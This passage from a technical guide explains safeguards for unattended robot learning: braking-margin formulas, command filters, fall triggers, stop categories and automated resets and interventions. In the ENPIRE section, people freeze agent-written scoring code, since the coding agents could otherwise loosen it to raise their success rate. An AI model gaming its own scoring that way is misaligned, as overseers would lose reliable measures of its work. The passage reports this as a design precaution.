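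The policy commanded only two tilt angles, and six struts are more than enough to produce them. The cut struts also kept some of their stiffness. A robot that needed all its actuators would probably have performed much worse with the same damage.

The struts ran for more than 80 hours in total without breaking by accident, but the robot wasn't precise. Even with intact struts, the algorithm used in the damage tests left the puck an average of 3.7 cm from the centre of a platform with sides 24 cm long. After about 80 hours of use, a worn strut was also 12 mm shorter at rest than a new one and stretched 12% further for the same turn of the motor. A policy trained on new struts may therefore need more training later, even if none has broken.

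## How do position bounds keep the robot in range without ending the run?

The overnight rig at Virginia Tech had two position bounds, both measured from the bottom of the swing. The policy controlled the arm freely up to the learning boundary at 0.25 rad, and the motor shut off at the stop limit at 0.35 rad. Between the two, a recovery command turned the arm around while training continued.

*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) points out that most modern arms have an outer bound, an emergency stop at the extremes of their range. Triggering it interrupts the whole training session, and an operator has to reactivate the arm. A team that wants to leave such an arm unattended has to add tighter limits that the robot can reach without stopping the session.

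### How wide the middle zone must be

The middle zone is useful only if the robot can stop inside it. The robot covers some distance before the recovery command takes effect, and more while it brakes. If it brakes at a constant rate, the zone must be at least this wide:

w = v·Δt + v²/(2d)

Here v is the robot's speed as it crosses the learning boundary, Δt is the delay and d is the deceleration. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance.

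On a pendulum, gravity does some of the braking. Take a frictionless pendulum with a 0.3 m arm and a weight at its end, and ignore the motor. As the arm rises from 0.25 to 0.35 rad, its energy of motion turns into height:

½L²ω² = gL(cos 0.25 − cos 0.35)

L is the length of the arm, ω is its speed at the learning boundary in radians per second, and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels out. The difference between the two cosines is 0.0295, so

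ω = √(2 × 9.81/0.3 × 0.0295) ≈ 1.4 rad/s

Gravity alone therefore turns the arm back in time only if the arm enters the middle zone at less than about 1.4 rad/s (80° per second). At that speed, the weight moves at 0.42 m/s and has 3 cm to stop.

A delay before the recovery command begins lowers the highest safe speed. A policy that runs 100 times a second may keep control for up to 0.01 s after the arm crosses the boundary. If the motor cancels gravity during that step, the arm doesn't slow down, and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.3 rad/s. At 20 commands a second, the arm could cross half of the middle zone before the recovery command began, and the highest safe speed would be about 1.0 rad/s.

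The calculation leaves out friction and the recovery current, which helped slow the arm, and any outward push from the policy during the delay, which would have sped it up. The arm never reached a stop limit, so it evidently entered the middle zone slowly enough. Other robots can't count on gravity to slow them. An arm that swings sideways has to brake with its motors alone, and if an arm swings down towards a table, its motors also have to counter its weight.

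### A cart that turns back before the end of its rail

*Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (Schenke and Bukarov, 2024) describes a teaching machine in which a motor drives a cart along a short rail. A rod with a weight on it swings freely from the cart. The policy has to swing the rod up and balance it upright by moving the cart back and forth. It sets the cart's speed 50 times a second, up to 0.5 m/s in either direction. If the cart moves more than 0.2 m from the centre, the machine shuts down and a user has to reset it.

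To avoid these shutdowns, a program tests each command against the following condition:

|x + 3·Tₛ·v*| ≥ 0.2 m

x is the cart's distance from the centre, v* is the policy's commanded speed, and Tₛ is the length of one step, 0.02 s. The sum is roughly where the cart would be after three steps at that speed. If the condition is true, the program drives the cart towards the centre at full speed until it is roughly at the centre, then returns control to the policy.

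At full speed, the cart covers 0.03 m in three steps, so the program intervenes once the cart reaches 0.17 m. At 0.1 m/s, it intervenes only from 0.194 m. A cart at 0.18 m can move back towards the centre without triggering the rule. The cart can therefore use nearly the whole rail when moving slowly, whereas a fixed boundary would have to be at 0.17 m for every speed.

The rule has no separate term for braking. If the recovery command takes effect one step late, a cart at full speed travels 0.01 m first and has 0.02 m left in which to stop, so it must brake at 6.25 m/s² or more, about two thirds of the acceleration of gravity. Schenke and Bukarov assume that the cart's built-in speed controller responds quickly compared with the swing of the rod. A heavier or faster cart would need a wider margin.

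Another rule limits the speed of the rod. If the rod reaches three turns a second (6π rad/s), the program commands the cart to stand still. The motor stays on, but the cart stops feeding energy into the rod, and friction in the bearing slows the rod down. The policy regains control only when the rod's speed has fallen to π/10 rad/s, a sixtieth of that limit. This rule mostly protects the training, because a policy that has to balance the rod learns little while the rod is spinning fast.

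The gap between the two thresholds prevents *chattering*, or rapid switching between the policy and the safeguard. A rod that turns full circles moves fastest at the bottom and slowest at the top. With a single threshold, the program could repeatedly take control near the bottom of a turn and return it near the top, and the policy could speed the rod up again each time. With the gap, the policy regains control only after the rod has lost too much energy to go over the top. The rod's speed then drops to zero for a moment at the end of each swing. This kind of gap is called *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it for the same reason. The cart's rule also has a gap, since the program takes control near the end of the rail but returns it only at the centre.

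Schenke and Bukarov trained ten policies for 30 minutes each, starting from different random networks. The weight was 29 cm from the pivot in five runs and 13.5 cm from it in the other five. The results varied widely between runs until about minute 25 and then became more alike. All ten policies learned to swing the rod up, and nine could keep it upright indefinitely, although some didn't hold the cart at the centre as they were supposed to. One policy had learned to use the recovery command as part of its swing-up. The manufacturer built the machine to tolerate unsuitable commands, so the bounds mainly prevented interruptions, and the runs provide little evidence of how well such rules protect fragile hardware.

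### Refusing, correcting and rescaling commands

A recovery command temporarily takes control of the robot from the policy. Many robot arms have a program that handles each unsafe command separately, so the policy can continue at the next step.

A program can discard an out-of-range command and let the run continue. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues did this with a UR3e, a small, rigid industrial arm. Many times a second, the policy and a force controller together set the hand's next position, and a program calculates the joint angles needed to reach it. If no joint angles reach that position, or if a joint would have to move too fast, the program discards the command and the arm holds still for that step. The program can't predict collisions, so it also measures the force at the hand and ends the attempt if the force is too high.

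The team trained this arm to fit a ring onto a bolt with 0.2 mm of clearance and a peg into a pulley with 0.05 mm. Each training session had 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of motion. With the two force controllers they tried, ring sessions averaged 34 and 45 contacts above the force limit, and peg sessions averaged 4 and 26. Each of these contacts ended the attempt but not the session.

Refusing out-of-range commands is easy to program, and it suits an arm that moves in small steps and can hold any position. Holding still is less safe when the arm is pressing on something, because it may keep pressing. A fast arm also can't stop within one step.

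Another option is to execute the nearest command that is allowed. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, calculate it by solving

minimise |u − a|² subject to G·u ≤ h

Here a is the list of joint movements the policy commands, and u is the list the robot executes. Each row of G and h expresses one limit. With a single joint, this is the same as saturation. If the joint is at 0.95 rad, its limit is 1.00 rad and the policy commands another 0.08 rad, the joint moves 0.05 rad. With several joints, the program computes the combination of movements within the limits that is closest to the whole command.

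Pham and colleagues used this on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. They set 36 limits on the position, speed and torque of the joints and 20 on the distances between parts of the robot and its surroundings. The closer the arm came to an obstacle, the more slowly it was allowed to approach, and within a minimum distance it had to move away. The arm learned to reach a fixed target next to a cake and didn't touch the cake in six hours of training. Maitan and colleagues' 2026 filter for a hydraulic cylinder uses a similar idea.

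Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, made it impossible for the policy to express an unsafe command. Their policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint. At every step, a program calculates the lowest and highest accelerations that are safe for that joint and converts m into an acceleration:

α = α_min + ½(1 + m)(α_max − α_min)

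Far from any limit, the safe range might be −10 to +10 rad/s², so m = 1 speeds the joint up as much as possible. Near the upper end of the joint's travel, the range might be −10 to −6 rad/s², so even m = 1 makes the joint brake. The program never has to reject or correct the policy's output, but the same output produces different accelerations at different positions.

### Why checking only the next step is not enough

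Suppose a joint has its limit at 1.00 rad. It is at 0.90 rad, moving towards the limit at 1 rad/s, and its motor can brake at no more than 2 rad/s². A program checks every 0.05 s whether the joint will still be in range at the next step. After one step the joint will be at 0.95 rad, so the program approves the command. But the joint needs 0.25 rad to stop, so it should have started braking at 0.75 rad. After a second step it is at the limit and still moving at 1 rad/s. Stopping within one step would then take 20 rad/s², ten times what the motor can do.

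*OptLayer* checks joint positions in this way, one step ahead. It also limits torque, so near the end of a joint's range there can be no command that satisfies both limits. Kiemel and Kröger criticise it for this. The six-hour run beside the cake doesn't show whether this conflict is a problem in practice, because a slow arm needs so little room to brake that it may never arise.

Checking more often doesn't solve the problem either. Kaspar, Munoz Osorio and Bock (2020), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization*, controlled a KUKA arm in steps of 5 milliseconds or less. Their program caps each joint's acceleration at the value that would bring the joint exactly to its limit at the end of the step:

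α_max = 2(q_max − q − q̇Δt)/Δt²

Here q is the joint's position, q̇ is its speed and q_max is its position limit. For the joint in the example, this formula gives 7,600 rad/s² at 0.90 rad, which is too high to restrict the joint. It requires braking only within about 0.005 rad of the limit. The program also caps speed and acceleration separately, and a low enough speed cap can keep the braking distance very short.

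Kaspar and colleagues added virtual walls to confine the robot's hand. If a wall and a joint limit conflict, their program enforces the joint limit, even if the hand has to go past the wall. This protects the arm, but it would be a poor choice if the wall protected something more valuable.

Kiemel and Kröger's program plans the whole stop in advance. For each joint, it finds the highest acceleration that still lets the joint stop exactly at its position limit by braking as hard as allowed. The calculation accounts for the time until the policy's next decision and limits *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, so braking takes time to reach full strength. Because the joint can still stop after every step, the next step also has at least one safe acceleration. The calculation takes about a tenth of a millisecond per joint.

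To test this, they rewarded a simulated seven-joint arm for moving as fast as possible, which drives every joint towards its limits. They generated 1,000 motions at 20 decisions a second and another 1,000 at 240, and none exceeded a position or speed limit. For comparison, they trained policies whose only protection was a penalty in the reward. When a violation cut the reward to zero, 42% of motions at the slower rate and 53% at the faster one still broke a limit. When the reward fell gradually as the joints approached their limits, those figures fell to 1% and 8%. The penalized policies also moved more slowly on average than the bounded ones.

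A separate range for each joint can't prevent collisions, because whether an arm hits a table depends on all its joints at once. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger (2022) therefore simulate each motion before the robot makes it. Every tenth of a second, their program adds a braking motion to the end of the policy's chosen motion and simulates both. The robot makes the chosen motion only if nothing collides and no torque is too high in the simulation, so it always has a tested way to stop. Otherwise, it follows the braking motion that passed at an earlier step.

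In simulations of ARMAR-6, a two-armed humanoid robot, a trained policy caused collisions in 65% of episodes without this check and in none with it. But parts that should have stayed 1 cm away from each other or from obstacles sometimes came within about 2 mm. The program tested distances only at intervals, and the arms didn't follow the planned motion exactly, so a safety distance has to allow for both.

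Simulating every motion also takes computing time. For eight seconds of motion, the program needed up to 4.2 seconds with ARMAR-6, but 12.9 seconds with a four-armed version, which is too slow for a real robot. The method also requires the shape and position of every obstacle, and the obstacles can't move. Kiemel and Kröger suggest using virtual walls to close off any area that has moving obstacles. In both of their projects, the policies learned in a simulator before running on a real arm, so neither project shows how the method performs over hours of learning on hardware.

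### Robots that fall

All these methods rely on the robot being safe once it has stopped. A robot in the middle of a step falls over if it freezes or its motors shut off. Its bounds therefore have to cover its balance as well as its joints, and its recovery command has to keep it on its feet.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg, in this way at Google. They defined a *trigger set*, a list of conditions under which the robot is close to falling but can still save itself. For the A1, the conditions were:

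- a body height below 0.2 m or above 0.3 m
- a tilt of more than 0.26 rad (15°) to the side, forwards or backwards
- a sideways speed above 0.5 m/s
- a sideways tipping speed above 0.5 rad/s

If any of these conditions is true, a recovery policy takes over and tries to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The speed conditions matter because a nearly upright robot may already be tipping too fast to save.

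Yang and colleagues first trained a neural network in simulation as the recovery policy. On the real robot, a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong.

In simulation, the program used a simplified model of the robot to predict the next 0.16 seconds under the learning policy, and returned control to that policy only if the robot would stay out of the trigger set throughout. The team couldn't run these predictions fast enough on the real robot, so the recovery controller kept control for one second each time it took over. Like the gap in the Lucas-Nülle rule, this one-second hold prevents rapid switching.

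In simulation, the Laikago, a larger robot related to the A1, learned to walk with its feet close together. It fell 551 times in 13,600 attempts without predictions and 204 times with predictions spanning 0.32 seconds. With these predictions, the recovery policy also took over almost twice as often.

The real robot learned three skills. It trained for 45 minutes to walk using less energy and for 29 minutes to walk with its feet close together, and it didn't fall during either. It also trained for 28 minutes to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, starting from a policy the team had already trained for this task in simulation. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls on this task.

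Balancing on two legs was much harder than saving energy, judging by how often the recovery controller was in control. In the energy-saving task, it controlled the robot for 20% of the steps at first and almost none at the end. In the two-leg task, its share fell only from about 82.5% to 67.5%, so the learning policy was still in control only about a third of the time at the end.

The policy chose quantities such as the stepping frequency and foot positions, and a separate controller calculated the motor torques. The robot's first attempts were therefore much gentler than random torques would have been, so the experiment can't show whether the same trigger set would protect a robot from random torques. Yang and colleagues report that methods that didn't hand control to a recovery policy couldn't get through ten attempts on the robot without a fall, which suggests that the gentler commands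 weren't enough on their own.

Recovery RL, an earlier method, also has a recovery policy but uses a neural network to predict danger. In the first batch of training with the feet close together, neither Recovery RL nor the trigger set let the robot fall. But Recovery RL took control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the trigger set, which left the learning policy much less time to practise under Recovery RL.

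### Choosing the bounds

An engineer can work inwards from the position where damage begins, such as a mechanical end stop or the surface of a table. The stop limit has to be far enough from that position for the robot to come to rest after its motors shut off. The learning boundary has to be further in than the stop limit by the width of the middle zone, calculated for the robot's top speed. Both need an extra margin for sensor error. If the remaining range is too small for the task, lowering the top speed is usually the best remedy, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

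A legged robot has no single position where damage begins. Yang and colleagues started from *capturability theory*, which calculates the point where a robot must place its feet to come to a stop after a disturbance. They chose trigger conditions that kept this point within 0.1 m for the A1. They then ran a random policy on the real robot and adjusted the conditions until the recovery controller could prevent falls. With someone present, this is a sensible test for other robots too, because a policy is roughly random in the first minutes of training.

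Bounds that are too tight also reduce performance. In simulation, Yang and colleagues halved the sideways speed and tipping speed at which the recovery policy took over. Average falls dropped from 335 to 275, a smaller change than the variation between runs. But the recovery policy took over more than twice as often, and the reward fell by more than half.

The learning boundary could also come from human demonstrations. A person guides the arm through the task several times while a program records the range of its hand's positions along each axis, and the engineer adds a margin. If the hand stayed between 42 and 55 cm from the base, a margin of 2 cm gives a boundary from 40 to 57 cm. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues suggest using demonstrations to set the ranges of their force controller's settings, but leave this for future work.

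A box drawn around the demonstrations can include places where the hand never went. If someone lowers a peg into a hole, the box allows the hand to go just as low beside the hole, where it would hit the table. The engineer can prevent this by making the lowest allowed height depend on how close the hand is to the hole. A box around the hand also doesn't limit the elbow, which may swing into something while the hand stays inside. People usually guide an arm slowly, so the engineer still has to base the width of the middle zone on the policy's top speed.

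## When does the robot stop, and what replaces the person who watches and resets it?

Position bounds and recovery commands make stops rarer, but a robot still has to halt when a bound fails or a sensor measures too much force. Halting the wrong way can make a walking robot fall over or an arm drop what it is holding. After a halt, an unattended run can continue only if a program can restart the robot and reset the scene.

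### Three ways to halt a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and cuts the power once the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop also brakes with the motors but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

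| Stop | Arm holding a load | Robot standing on legs | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: cut the power at once | The arm drops unless it has mechanical brakes, and some grippers let go | The robot collapses | Usually needs a person |
| Category 1: brake, then cut the power | The arm stops smoothly, but then needs mechanical brakes to stay up | The robot can lie down before the power goes off | Often needs a person |
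| Category 2: brake and keep the power on | The motors keep holding the arm and the load | The robot can keep standing if its balance controller still works | A program can resume training |

Many industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, clamps these brakes onto moving joints, wearing the brakes and jolting the gears. Many cheaper research arms have no brakes, so they fall when the power is cut.

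A category 2 stop suits unattended training best, but it depends on the same motors, sensors and software that may have caused the problem. If an encoder reports the wrong angle, the motor meant to hold the arm still may drive it into its end stop. The motors also heat up while they hold a load. A cautious engineer would use category 2 for ordinary faults and cut power only if the robot doesn't come to rest.

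The stop limits on the Virginia Tech rig acted much like a category 0 stop, although the supply stayed connected.

Whether a restart needs a person also depends on what triggered the stop. After someone presses an emergency switch, a person has to release it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the robot. A training program can clear a stop it triggered itself. But if it always does so, the robot could repeat the same harmful motion all night, so the program should leave the robot stopped after a few stops in quick succession.

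### Stopping distances on an assembly arm

Few teams publish the numbers behind their stops. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) gives them for a Doosan M0609, a six-joint arm that can carry 6 kg, which assembles seven puzzle pieces into a cube. Its policy learned in a simulator, so the stops only had to protect the arm from a trained policy. The figures are the team's own claims and are not entirely consistent.

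The arm stops automatically if it meets an external force above 5 N, about the weight of half a kilogram. Its hand has to stay within a space 1 m wide, 1 m deep and 0.8 m high, and its joints have to stay 5° or 10° inside the manufacturer's limits. A person can also stop it by pressing a button that disconnects the power, sending a software command, or saying the Korean word for "stop".

Oh and colleagues write that every emergency stop takes effect within 100 milliseconds and that the arm brakes at no more than 2 m/s². At that rate, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs 250 milliseconds to stop, so the 100 milliseconds are probably the delay before braking begins. If so, the arm would travel 5 cm during the delay and another 6 cm while braking.

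The spoken command took 1.2 seconds on average to stop the arm, including braking. At 0.5 m/s, the arm would travel about half a metre in that time. A voice command is useful to someone whose hands are full, but it's too slow to prevent most collisions.

### How sensitive a stop should be

A low force threshold seems safer than a high one, but in a fast collision it makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose an arm runs into a surface that pushes back with k newtons for every metre the arm presses into it. If the arm keeps moving until it has braked, the force peaks at roughly

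F_peak = F_stop + k·(v·Δt + v²/(2d))

F_stop is the threshold, and the term multiplied by k is the stopping distance, calculated like the width of the middle zone. The table uses the Doosan arm's delay and deceleration, and a fairly soft surface with k = 10,000 N/m, or 10 N per millimetre.

| Speed at contact | Peak force with a 5 N threshold | Peak force with a 20 N threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 15 N | 30 N |
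| 10 cm/s | 130 N | 145 N |

At 10 cm/s, most of the force builds up after the arm has passed the threshold. Halving the delay would cut the 130 N peak to 80 N, and halving the speed would cut it to about 61 N. Real peaks would be lower on a compliant arm because it gives way under contact.

A low threshold also causes false alarms. Suppose the force readings of an arm that is touching nothing follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.25 N, and a program checks them 100 times a second. A reading passes 5 N only about once in 16,000 checks, but a 12-hour night has 4.3 million checks, so the arm would stop falsely about 270 times. With a threshold of 7.5 N, it would stop falsely about once in 120 nights.

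The robot could also keep the 5 N threshold and stop only when two readings in a row exceed it. If the errors in successive readings are independent, this cuts false alarms to about one in 60 nights and delays a real stop by only a hundredth of a second.

The right threshold also depends on how much a stop disrupts training. The arm that Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained to fit rings and pegs could exceed its force limit dozens of times in one session. Training would have been impractical if a person had to restart the arm each time, but each stop ended only the current attempt. A robot that can easily reset itself can therefore have tighter limits than one that has to wait for a person.

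### A robot that walks back by itself

A robot learning to walk soon leaves its training area, and someone has to carry it back. One early system for learning to walk on a physical robot needed more than a hundred manual resets in a single run. Ha, Xu and colleagues removed most of this work in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) by having the robot practise walking in opposite directions.

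The robot was a Minitaur, a four-legged machine weighing about 7 kg. It learned one policy for walking forwards and another for walking backwards. Before each attempt, a program checked whether the centre of the training area was in front of the robot or behind it, and had the robot practise walking in that direction. If the robot came close to the edge and was still heading outwards, the program ended the attempt early.

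Alternating between the two directions would not have worked, because the robot may learn one faster than the other and gradually drift out of the area. The method also needs every task to have an opposite, and it needs even a poor policy to move the robot slightly in the right direction. The second condition was usually met after 10 to 20 attempts, when the robot began to move at least a centimetre at a time.

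The robot learned both directions in about an hour and a half on flat ground, in an area of 5 by 2 metres. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets. The third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner.

The team also trained the robot on a foam mattress for 5.5 hours and on a patchwork of rubber doormats for 4.5 hours. Training on these surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, so someone still had to stay nearby. Ha and colleagues attribute the resets mostly to the smaller training areas. The mattress was only 1.85 by 1.3 metres, and the robot was 0.6 metres long. In simulations with areas of similar sizes, the robot left the area 5 to 10% as often as one that practised a single direction, but small areas still caused more failures than large ones.

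The robot also had to get up after falling. The team designed a stand-up routine by hand, which was fairly easy because the Minitaur has simple legs. Each use took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking. To reduce falls, the team gave the learning algorithm the goal of keeping the body's tilt within 15° forwards and backwards and 30° sideways. The algorithm could miss this goal, so the robot could still fall. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk with this goal and more than 100 times without it.

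The robot tangled itself in its cables as it turned, so the team hung them from a rod 2.5 metres above the floor. The rod swung on a hinge to follow the robot.

### Stopping before a reset becomes impossible

Ha and colleagues planned to replace their stand-up routine with one the robot would learn alongside walking. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2018) had described a method of this kind, which trains one policy to do the task and a second to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state.

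The second policy earns reward for getting back to the start. As it practises, a neural network learns to estimate how much reward it can still earn if the robot takes action a in situation s. A program aborts the attempt if

Q_reset(s, a) < q_min

Q_reset is the network's estimate, and q_min is a threshold the engineer chooses. When Q_reset falls below q_min, the reset policy takes over while it still has a good chance of succeeding.

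Suppose a robot is learning to push a cup across a table. The estimate falls as the cup nears the edge, because the robot can't retrieve a cup from the floor. The program ends the attempt before the cup falls, without an engineer having to specify that the edge is dangerous, and the reset policy pushes the cup back.

However, the robot has to learn this estimate from experience. The estimate is unreliable early in training, so the robot may have to knock a few cups off before it can recognise the danger. A higher threshold prevents more of these accidents, but it also ends many attempts that would have been harmless. A robot that has a fragile arm or handles an expensive object would so need fixed limits as a backup from the start.

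### Eight stations that reset themselves

By 2026, *coding agents* (AI programs that write and run software) could write reset routines for fairly intricate tasks. In the ENPIRE system, Xiao and colleagues gave each of their eight two-armed stations its own agent.

Before training, coding agents write the code for each task's safety limits, scoring and reset. People assess the code and the agents revise it. The team then freezes it, so the agents can use it during training but not change it. Otherwise, the agents could pursue their goal of raising the success rate by loosening the scoring. The agents run commands without asking for approval and have unrestricted internet access.

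The safety limits restrict the arms' positions and movements to a region large enough for the task. If a robot exceeds a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and an automatic reset begins, so the robot can keep making attempts overnight.

To create the scoring code, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the code has to be. An agent then tries different tests until its code reliably tells successes from failures. For inserting a pin, the code combines the pin's alignment in the camera image, its depth in the hole and the estimated force. For fastening a zip tie, the code uses two cameras, because from one angle the strap can appear to be through the head when it isn't.

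The reset code combines ready-made tools for recognising objects and planning movements. To reset a graphics processor that is seated in its socket, the program:

1. finds the circuit board and the socket in the camera images
2. grips the processor and checks the gripper's torque to confirm that it has a firm hold
3. pulls the processor out and carries it to a waiting position along a path that avoids collisions

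The agents also add checks for failed steps and repeat those steps when necessary. A reset often leaves the robot just before the hardest part of the task instead of at the beginning, for instance with the pin already held above the hole, so the robot spends its practice time on that part.

Once the code is frozen, the agents can work on the policy without human help. They choose training methods, change settings, study recordings of failures and copy successful ideas from one another. The times below cover this stage but not the setup with human guidance.

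| Task | One robot | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into its target position | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inserting pins into 4 mm holes | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

Eight robots were only about two and a half times as fast as one. Each robot stood idle while its agent read logs or wrote code, and in larger teams the agents spent more time reading each other's work. All three agents tested solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

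Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a run as a success if the robot completes the task with up to eight retries. This makes the figure a poor measure of how often the robot succeeds the first time. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time would reach about 99% in nine tries. In practice the tries aren't independent, because the policy can react to what went wrong. The team argues that recovering from a mistake is part of the skill, which is reasonable for unattended training, where a robot that can try again needs fewer resets.

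The setup still involved people. The team describes the human work on limits, scoring and resets as a one-time effort, but each new task needs its own code. The team also thanks five people in the acknowledgements for operating the fleet, so the stations probably needed some attention during the experiments.

### Programs that correct the robot during an attempt

A reset happens between attempts, but people often help during an attempt too. In HIL-SERL, a training method published in 2025, an operator watches the robot and takes over by remote control to correct it when it gets into trouble. Each takeover is called an *intervention*, and the algorithm learns from these corrections as well as from the robot's own attempts.

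Several teams replaced the human operator with a program in 2026. Chen and colleagues built AGPS, which uses an AI model that can interpret images. Liu and colleagues built AutoSERL, which follows a single recorded demonstration. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues trained a second policy to decide who should control the robot.

| | AGPS | AutoSERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Camera images, compared with 10 to 20 demonstrations | The hand's distance from one demonstration, and whether the hand is stuck | Camera images and the results of recent control choices |
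| When it takes over | When the images differ too much from the demonstrations | When the hand is more than 2 cm away, or makes no progress near the object | When it estimates that help will earn more reward than the learning policy |
| How it helps | Moves the arm to a better position, or confines it to a box | Moves the hand back to the demonstrated path, or replays part of it | Moves the hand back to a demonstrated path, or runs a programmed plan |
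| Human work that remains | Demonstrations, example images for scoring, some resets | One demonstration, scoring every attempt | Demonstrations, emergency takeovers |

AutoSERL has the simplest rules. At every step, it compares the hand's position with a short stretch of the demonstration that slides forward during the attempt. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that stretch, AutoSERL moves it there, unless this would pull the hand backwards. If the hand has made almost no progress for 20 steps while close to the object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.

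These distances involve the same compromise as a force threshold. Liu and colleagues tried starting an intervention at 0.5 cm and at 4 cm, and both worked worse than 2 cm. The 0.5 cm setting interrupted the robot so often that it explored too little, and the 4 cm setting gave it too little help.

AGPS measures how much each demonstration differs from the others and sets its intervention threshold so that 95% fall below it. Roughly one correct demonstration in twenty would therefore trigger a needless intervention. This is acceptable because an intervention only pauses the robot while the AI model examines the scene. The model is too slow to control the robot continuously, so the method doesn't suit fast tasks.

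UniIntervene++ decides whether to intervene at regular points rather than waiting for a particular error. At each point, it estimates how much reward would follow from leaving the learning policy in control, returning to a demonstrated path or running the programmed plan. It subtracts a small penalty for each kind of help to avoid unnecessary help.

If the helpers always do the work, the program has no way to measure whether the policy has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore withholds help at intervals and measures how far the policy gets along the demonstrated path by itself. After several good results, it lengthens these unaided periods. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% early in training to 91% at the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

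### How they compare with a human operator

Liu and colleagues measured how long a robot had to train before it succeeded 50 times out of 50. AutoSERL was faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks that involved hanging up an object. For instance, it took 25 minutes to learn to hang up a correction tape dispenser, compared with 60 for HIL-SERL. The two were equally fast at inserting a plug and opening a drawer, and HIL-SERL was two minutes faster at inserting a USB connector. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations, while AutoSERL had only one.

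Every part of AutoSERL mattered. Without the rule for a stuck hand, it did worse than training with no interventions, because the program sometimes guided the hand into a position it couldn't get out of. AutoSERL normally switches itself off after the robot has succeeded with fewer than ten interventions in an attempt. When the team removed this rule from the drawer task, the policy improved for a while and then got worse. An automated supervisor can therefore do harm if it can't undo its own mistakes or doesn't stop intervening at the right time.

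With AGPS, a robot learned to insert a USB connector reliably in 8 minutes and to hang a decorative knot on a hook in 50 minutes. HIL-SERL did not succeed once in the first 42 minutes of the knot task. Success was measured over only ten trials at a time.

A supervisor can help a robot learn a task that the supervisor can't do itself. In AGPS, the AI model's own plans never succeeded at inserting the USB connector, because it couldn't locate the port precisely enough. But it could draw a box around the port, and keeping the robot inside that box prevented a lot of wasted exploration.

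In experiments by Lin and colleagues, UniIntervene++ averaged a 90% success rate across five tasks, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. Each task had 60 test episodes, so some of the differences are small. In the ring task, UniIntervene++ succeeded in two more episodes than the next-best method.

The same team also tested AutoSERL and got worse results than Liu and colleagues had reported, partly because the tasks were different. Its average success rate was 74%, and a person still had to control the robot for 14% of the steps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the robot already held or was equipped with what it needed, and the policy didn't control the gripper, but the ring task requires a grasp. When the gripper closed on nothing, AutoSERL guided it empty along the rest of the path. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again, because its programmed plan included that step. Without the plan,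 UniIntervene++ never succeeded at the ring task or at folding a towel.

### The human work that remains

Under UniIntervene++, a person controlled the robot for only 0.8% of the training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. But human and automated help together controlled the robot for 56% of the steps under UniIntervene++, so the program took over the operator's work without reducing the total amount of assistance.

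A robot can need someone present even if that person rarely controls it. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for 0.3% of that time, or about 24 seconds. Those seconds mostly came early in training, when the policy entered unsafe states and someone had to take over, so a person had to stay in the room for at least that phase. The 0.3% includes only steps under human control, so it would leave out any time spent rearranging objects between attempts.

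Chen and colleagues report that AGPS needed no human interventions, but people still reset the scene by hand, particularly when the robot was folding a towel. They suggest training a separate policy to unfold the towel. Liu and colleagues automated the corrections, but a person still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, so the robot could not be left alone overnight.

ENPIRE automates scoring and resets, which AGPS and AutoSERL only partly automate, but those two can correct a robot in the middle of an attempt. Combining the two approaches would remove most of the routine work. A person would still have to provide demonstrations, approve the code for each new task and deal with faults that no program recognises.

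## How do safeguards change what the policy learns?

The observations, commands and rewards that a learning algorithm receives do not distinguish the robot's own behaviour from the effects of its safeguards. If a safeguard turns an arm back whenever it passes 0.25 rad, the policy adapts to this as it does to gravity. In effect, the robot and its safeguards form a single environment. Safeguards can therefore stop exploration, cause the algorithm to credit the wrong actions, let the policy increase its return by triggering a stop, and leave the policy dependent on them.

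### Saturation can end exploration

Suppose a policy on the Virginia Tech rig has raised its mean command to 2 A, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 A. The cap is 0.75 A. A command falls below the cap only if the noise lowers it by more than 1.25 A, about 4.2 standard deviations. That happens about once in 65,000 steps, or once every 11 minutes at 100 commands a second. At all other steps, the motor receives exactly 0.75 A, even though the commands vary.

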